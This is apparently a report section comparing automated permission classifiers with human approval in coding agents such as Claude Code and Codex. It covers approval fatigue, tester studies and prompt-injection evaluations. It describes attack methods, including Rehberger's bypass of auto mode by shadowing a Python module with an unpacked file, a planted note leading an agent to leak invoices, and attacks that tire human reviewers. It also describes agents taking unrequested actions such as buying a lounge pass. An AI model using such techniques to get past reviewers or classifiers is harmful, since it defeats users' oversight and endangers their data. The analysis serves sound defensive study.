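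The share of blocked calls poorly predicted the number of lost tasks. In the banking environment, the stricter voter blocked 91% of calls, but completion fell only from 38.2% to 37.5%. In the workspace environment, it blocked 85% and completion fell from 26.4% to 16.3%, although no attack there had succeeded even without a voter. Retries of the same action may explain some of the difference, because each one adds another blocked call without putting another task at risk.

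Blocking could also lead the agent into a different attack. In a separate run of 389 cases, the stricter voter prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 5 others succeeded only with it in place. For the lenient voter, the figures were 29 and 22.

Ray's more general rule allows for these effects. Let *G* be the expected later cost after blocking minus the expected later cost after allowing the action. The voter should then block when

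*p* ≥ (*C* + *G*)/(*C* + *H*).

With *C* = £1 and *H* = £99, the threshold is 1% if a block has no later effects. If each block adds an average of £4 in failed attempts and new risks, the threshold rises to 5%. If a block usually leads the agent to a safer plan, *G* is negative and the threshold falls. A designer can estimate *G* only by running the agent with the voter switched on, because recordings of an agent that never met a block don't show how it would respond to one.

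## How automated voters compare with human approval and with no check

Wrongful blocks are worth accepting only if the voter prevents more harm than the alternative. In a coding agent, the alternative is usually a person who clicks "approve" or no check at all. Claude Code offers all three. In manual mode, it asks the user before most file edits, shell commands and network requests. In bypass mode, it runs almost everything without asking. In auto mode, a classifier reviews actions in the user's place.

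Codex users had a similar choice between frequent prompts and full access until April 2026, when OpenAI released its reviewing agent, Auto-review. OpenAI describes this as a change of reviewer, because the sandbox and the requests that need approval stay the same. According to Trębacz and colleagues, sessions with Auto-review stop for a person about 200 times less often than sessions in manual mode.

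### Habitual approval

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts. It had reported 93% in March. However, users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for a whole piece of work. Anthropic takes this contrast as a sign that many people approve individual commands by reflex.

The approval rate alone is weak evidence of this, because most prompts concern harmless commands. If one action in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all actions. People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring a different design.

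Many users take steps to avoid approval prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic counted 5% who allowed every command and another 43% who allowed a whole programming language, for example any command beginning with "python", which has almost the same effect. It is unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule, so either about half or about a quarter of users had a rule broad enough to skip review of almost any code. A quarter of interactive sessions also started in bypass mode.

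OpenAI found similar rules among its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues report that a sizable minority allowed every command beginning with "python", and that one person's settings always allowed a command that starts a second Codex agent with its safeguards off.

People who read an approval prompt may still not know what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the user had set the agent to approve actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

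Some of the shift away from approval prompts may be a reasonable change in how people supervise. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Watching and interrupting can work well when the agent drifts off course over several minutes, but not when a command deletes a database in a second.

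### One dangerous command among routine ones

To measure how well people review prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour mattered. Anthropic then compared their decisions with the classifier's decisions on the same commands:

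| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

Anthropic published the totals for rejected and blocked commands, the 800 and the 6, and the other counts follow from those.

The table also shows that adding a person as a second voter would have stopped few additional commands. If both the tester and the classifier had needed to approve each command, they would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers rejected 15% of the commands that the classifier caught but only 5% of those it missed.

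Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that human attention is limited, which fits the testers' decline. In its example, a reviewer can read five requests a day carefully but, given 500, will be approving by habit long before the last. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline, because the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have differed from the others, for instance by working faster and reading less.

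An attacker could exploit such habits. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Google DeepMind work that describes possible attacks designed to tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries.

A gap of 75 percentage points is far too large to be chance, but the study has important limits. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command ran, so they may have read less carefully than a developer whose own database was at risk. But knowing they were being evaluated could have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic was testing its own product, and its announcement does not list the commands.

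The study did not measure wrongful blocks, so a voter that rejected everything would have scored 100%. The classifier's false-positive rate was 0.4% in Anthropic's March tests, but the company has since made the classifier stricter in several ways, so that rate may have changed.

### When people review more carefully

In two smaller studies, people did much better than 13.6%, though the conditions differed from ordinary coding. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people with no professional software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who decided on every action blocked these seven 59.6% of the time.

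For another group, a model reviewed the actions first and passed the doubtful ones to the participant. It flagged all seven unrequested actions, but the participants blocked only 53.9% of them and approved the rest. The model also flagged three of the 11 actions that the task required. It would have stopped those three if it had been able to block actions by itself, but the participants let them run.

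Some of those approvals may not have been mistakes. Most participants allowed the assistant to phone the airport and confirm the flight, which the user had not requested but might well have welcomed. A user who understands such a prompt can authorise the action by approving it, while an automated voter has to predict whether the user would want it.

Yan also tested whether people could decide in advance by having some participants write standing rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. They blocked the smallest share of unrequested actions, 39.6%.

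Better prompts can also help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) covers actions that look harmless unless the reviewer knows what came before. In its main example, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A planted note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look ordinary.

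Each of 80 volunteers made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests. With a conventional prompt, they approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. When the prompt added the user's original instructions and a log of the agent's earlier steps, they approved 32.5%. With a summary of what the action would do, linked to the relevant steps, they approved 24.2%, although the improvement over the log could be due to chance.

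The better prompts took longer to read. The median decision took 33 seconds with the linked summary and 16 seconds with the conventional prompt. At 33 seconds each, 100 prompts would take about 55 minutes. Participants also approved slightly fewer safe requests with the linked summary (85.8%, compared with 91.7% with the conventional prompt).

| Reviewers | Unwanted requests | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|
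| Paid testers, coding | 1 in each session | 13.6% |
| Non-developers, everyday tasks | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Volunteers, conventional prompt | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Volunteers, linked summary | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |

The participants and tasks differed too much for an exact comparison, but the frequency of unwanted requests probably explains part of the gap. People who see an unwanted request every two or three prompts have a reason to keep reading. Harmful actions are rare in real use, so Anthropic's study is more realistic in this respect. Hossain and colleagues also expect habit to become the main danger when violations are rare.

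They also tested their system as an automatic gate, with no person involved. It traced which files the agent had made from which data, and it blocked an action if it found a violation or lacked the evidence to decide. With an agent based on a small Llama model, forbidden effects occurred in 52 of 120 attack runs without the gate and in 6 with it. The agent completed 104 of 120 legitimate runs without the gate and 100 with it. Results with a Qwen agent were similar. The gate greatly reduced forbidden effects with little loss of legitimate work, but this depends on complete records. When the gate had records of only some of the agent's activity, the completion rate for legitimate runs fell to 76.7%, because the gate blocked actions whenever evidence was missing.

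### Flagged sessions from real use

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It sampled sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from users who had agreed to let it analyse their data. A model graded the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant harm at least as severe as deleting rows from a production database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions.

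Unlike the testers' study, this comparison covered people's own projects. But users chose their own mode, so the difference may come partly from which users chose each mode and what work they used it for. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Users who follow that advice move their most dangerous work into manual mode, which would raise manual mode's rate of serious harm even if both kinds of review were equally good.

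The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. Suppose the safety systems flagged one in 1,000 manual sessions and three in 1,000 auto-mode sessions. In a million sessions of each kind, they would find serious unrequested harm in 63 manual sessions and 72 auto-mode sessions, so auto mode would have the higher rate of detected harm. Anthropic gives neither the flagging rates nor the number of sessions, so the result is consistent with the testers' study but adds only modest support.

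Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode produced about 25% more pull requests (proposed sets of code changes), but these customers chose to use it, so auto mode may not have caused the increase. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a denial, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. Mistakes alone could also produce that rate, because with a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 checks has a 10% chance of at least one wrongful block.

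### Attacks with and without a reviewer

Two outside companies tested the classifier against attacks. Apollo Research ran a two-week pilot in which it inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic used them to strengthen the classifier. Apollo then tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The strengthened classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but it missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. The fall in the miss rate mentioned earlier, from 12% to 7%, covers both the shared and the unseen attacks.

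Testing on unseen attacks matters because a developer could otherwise fix only the examples it had received. If the classifier had originally missed 12% of the unseen attacks too, the retest would imply a new miss rate of just under 8%, so most of the improvement seems to have carried over. Anthropic does not report a false-positive rate from the test, so it is unclear how much more legitimate work the stricter classifier blocks.

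Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes one way voters can end up blocking useful work. A voter that steps in when the agent introduces a risky change may block work that would never have caused harm, but one that waits until the agent runs or publishes the change has fewer chances to stop it.

The Trajectory Labs evaluation gives the clearest comparison with having no check. It used 72 scenarios in which planted instructions tried to make an agent leak data, commit fraud or steal credentials, and it ran each one ten times, with and without each product's reviewer. With GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, successful attacks fell from 137 of 720 (19.03%) to 42 (5.83%). With recent Claude models in Claude Code, the average rate fell from 0.09% to zero. If that average covers the three Claude models that Trajectory Labs tested in auto mode, 0.09% amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts.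 A voter adds much less when the model already resists the attack. The choice of model mattered more than the voter here, because GPT-5.6 Sol with its reviewer was still far more vulnerable than the Claude models without theirs.

Attacks could still succeed in real use, even though none succeeded in the 72 scenarios. The true share of similar scenarios in which an attack would work could be as high as about 4%. This estimate uses the number of scenarios rather than the number of runs because ten runs of one scenario are not ten separate attacks.

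The comparison between products also needs care, because both agents used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs had built, without the safeguards in each company's own browser extension, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

### OpenAI's figures for Auto-review

OpenAI published its own measurements in April 2026, when the reviewer ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Real requests to leave the sandbox | 99.1% approved |
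| Synthetic overeager actions | 90.3% denied |
| Synthetic prompt injections, three categories | 99.3% denied |

The 99.1% comes from requests inside OpenAI that users had approved in March 2026. It therefore measures agreement with human approval, which is a doubtful standard if people approve by habit. Users may have been wrong to approve some of the 0.9% that the reviewer denied, in which case the false-positive rate would be lower than 0.9%.

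The three injection categories were running an attacker's code, leaking secrets and uploading data to an outsider. When Trębacz and colleagues also counted destructive deletions and tampering with data, the share denied fell to 90.2%. They say that the reviewer allowed most of the missed cases because it judged them not serious enough, and that the researchers often agreed.

OpenAI's results look much better than those from Trajectory Labs, where Auto-review and the sandbox together removed about 69% of successful attacks. OpenAI gave the reviewer harmful requests to judge, while Trajectory Labs ran the whole product, in which some harmful actions may never have reached the reviewer. The attacks and the agent's model also differed. The test of the whole product is more relevant to a company deciding whether to rely on Auto-review.

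Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security, and they do not expect systems of this kind to do so. They also say it should not count as protection against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could write a harmless-looking request or do its damage inside the sandbox.

### Whether a voter is a security boundary

A security boundary, such as a sandbox that blocks all network access, is supposed to hold whatever the attacker tries. The day after Anthropic's announcement, the software developer Simon Willison, who often writes about prompt injection, questioned how far the classifier could serve as one. Willison (2026) accepted that it was better than constant requests for approval but pointed out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He also asked for more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results.

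Willison's example was a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download model files before it runs the tests. The download tool is malicious and sends the user's data to the attacker. Installing a tool and running tests are ordinary steps, so the voter has no obvious reason to reject either. Willison preferred to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published a working attack on auto mode with Claude Opus 5, which he said succeeded 80% of the time. As Willison (2026) describes it, the agent downloaded and unpacked an archive, then ran Python code that used a standard module. One of the unpacked files had the same name as another module the code needed, so Python ran the attacker's file instead. The attack did not depend on the model following hidden instructions, so tests based on them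 would not have covered it.

In a few runs, the agent noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but the classifier blocked the command. A false positive can therefore prolong an attack as well as prevent useful work.

Rehberger's result is consistent with the zero from Trajectory Labs. Testing a voter against a fixed set of attacks can show that it lowers risk, but an attacker needs only one method that works and can keep looking for it. Rehberger and Willison both concluded that unattended agents need a sandbox with restricted network access and no credentials within reach.

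Anthropic's position is close to theirs. Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, reports that the company closed Rehberger's report without treating it as a vulnerability. According to Crosley, Anthropic regards auto mode as a convenience backed by a best-effort classifier, and says the real boundary is operating-system isolation together with network traffic control. Anthropic's documentation also says auto mode "does not guarantee safety".

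The remaining disagreement is about the default mode. By late November 2026, auto mode was the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code on every plan, so many people will use the classifier without setting up a sandbox. That is probably an improvement for someone who would otherwise have approved everything or used bypass mode. It could make things worse for someone who stops reading each prompt carefully, or who takes the default as a sign that a sandbox is unnecessary.

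### Human review for high-stakes changes

For high-stakes changes to production systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves, even though its own testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Those testers saw one dangerous prompt among many routine ones, on a project that wasn't theirs. A developer who turns on manual review for a single database migration has fewer prompts to read, expects danger and knows the system. The other two studies suggest that people do better when they have reason to expect unwanted requests and can see what an action would do, though neither study tested developers on production systems.

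Some of Anthropic's customers combine automated and human review. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an engineer at Gusto describes leaving auto mode to check each tool call by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, uses auto mode for all of his coding but checks the agent's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out. An engineering manager at Garner Health set the classifier not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose these satisfied customers, so their accounts show how people combine the two kinds of review but not how often either one fails.
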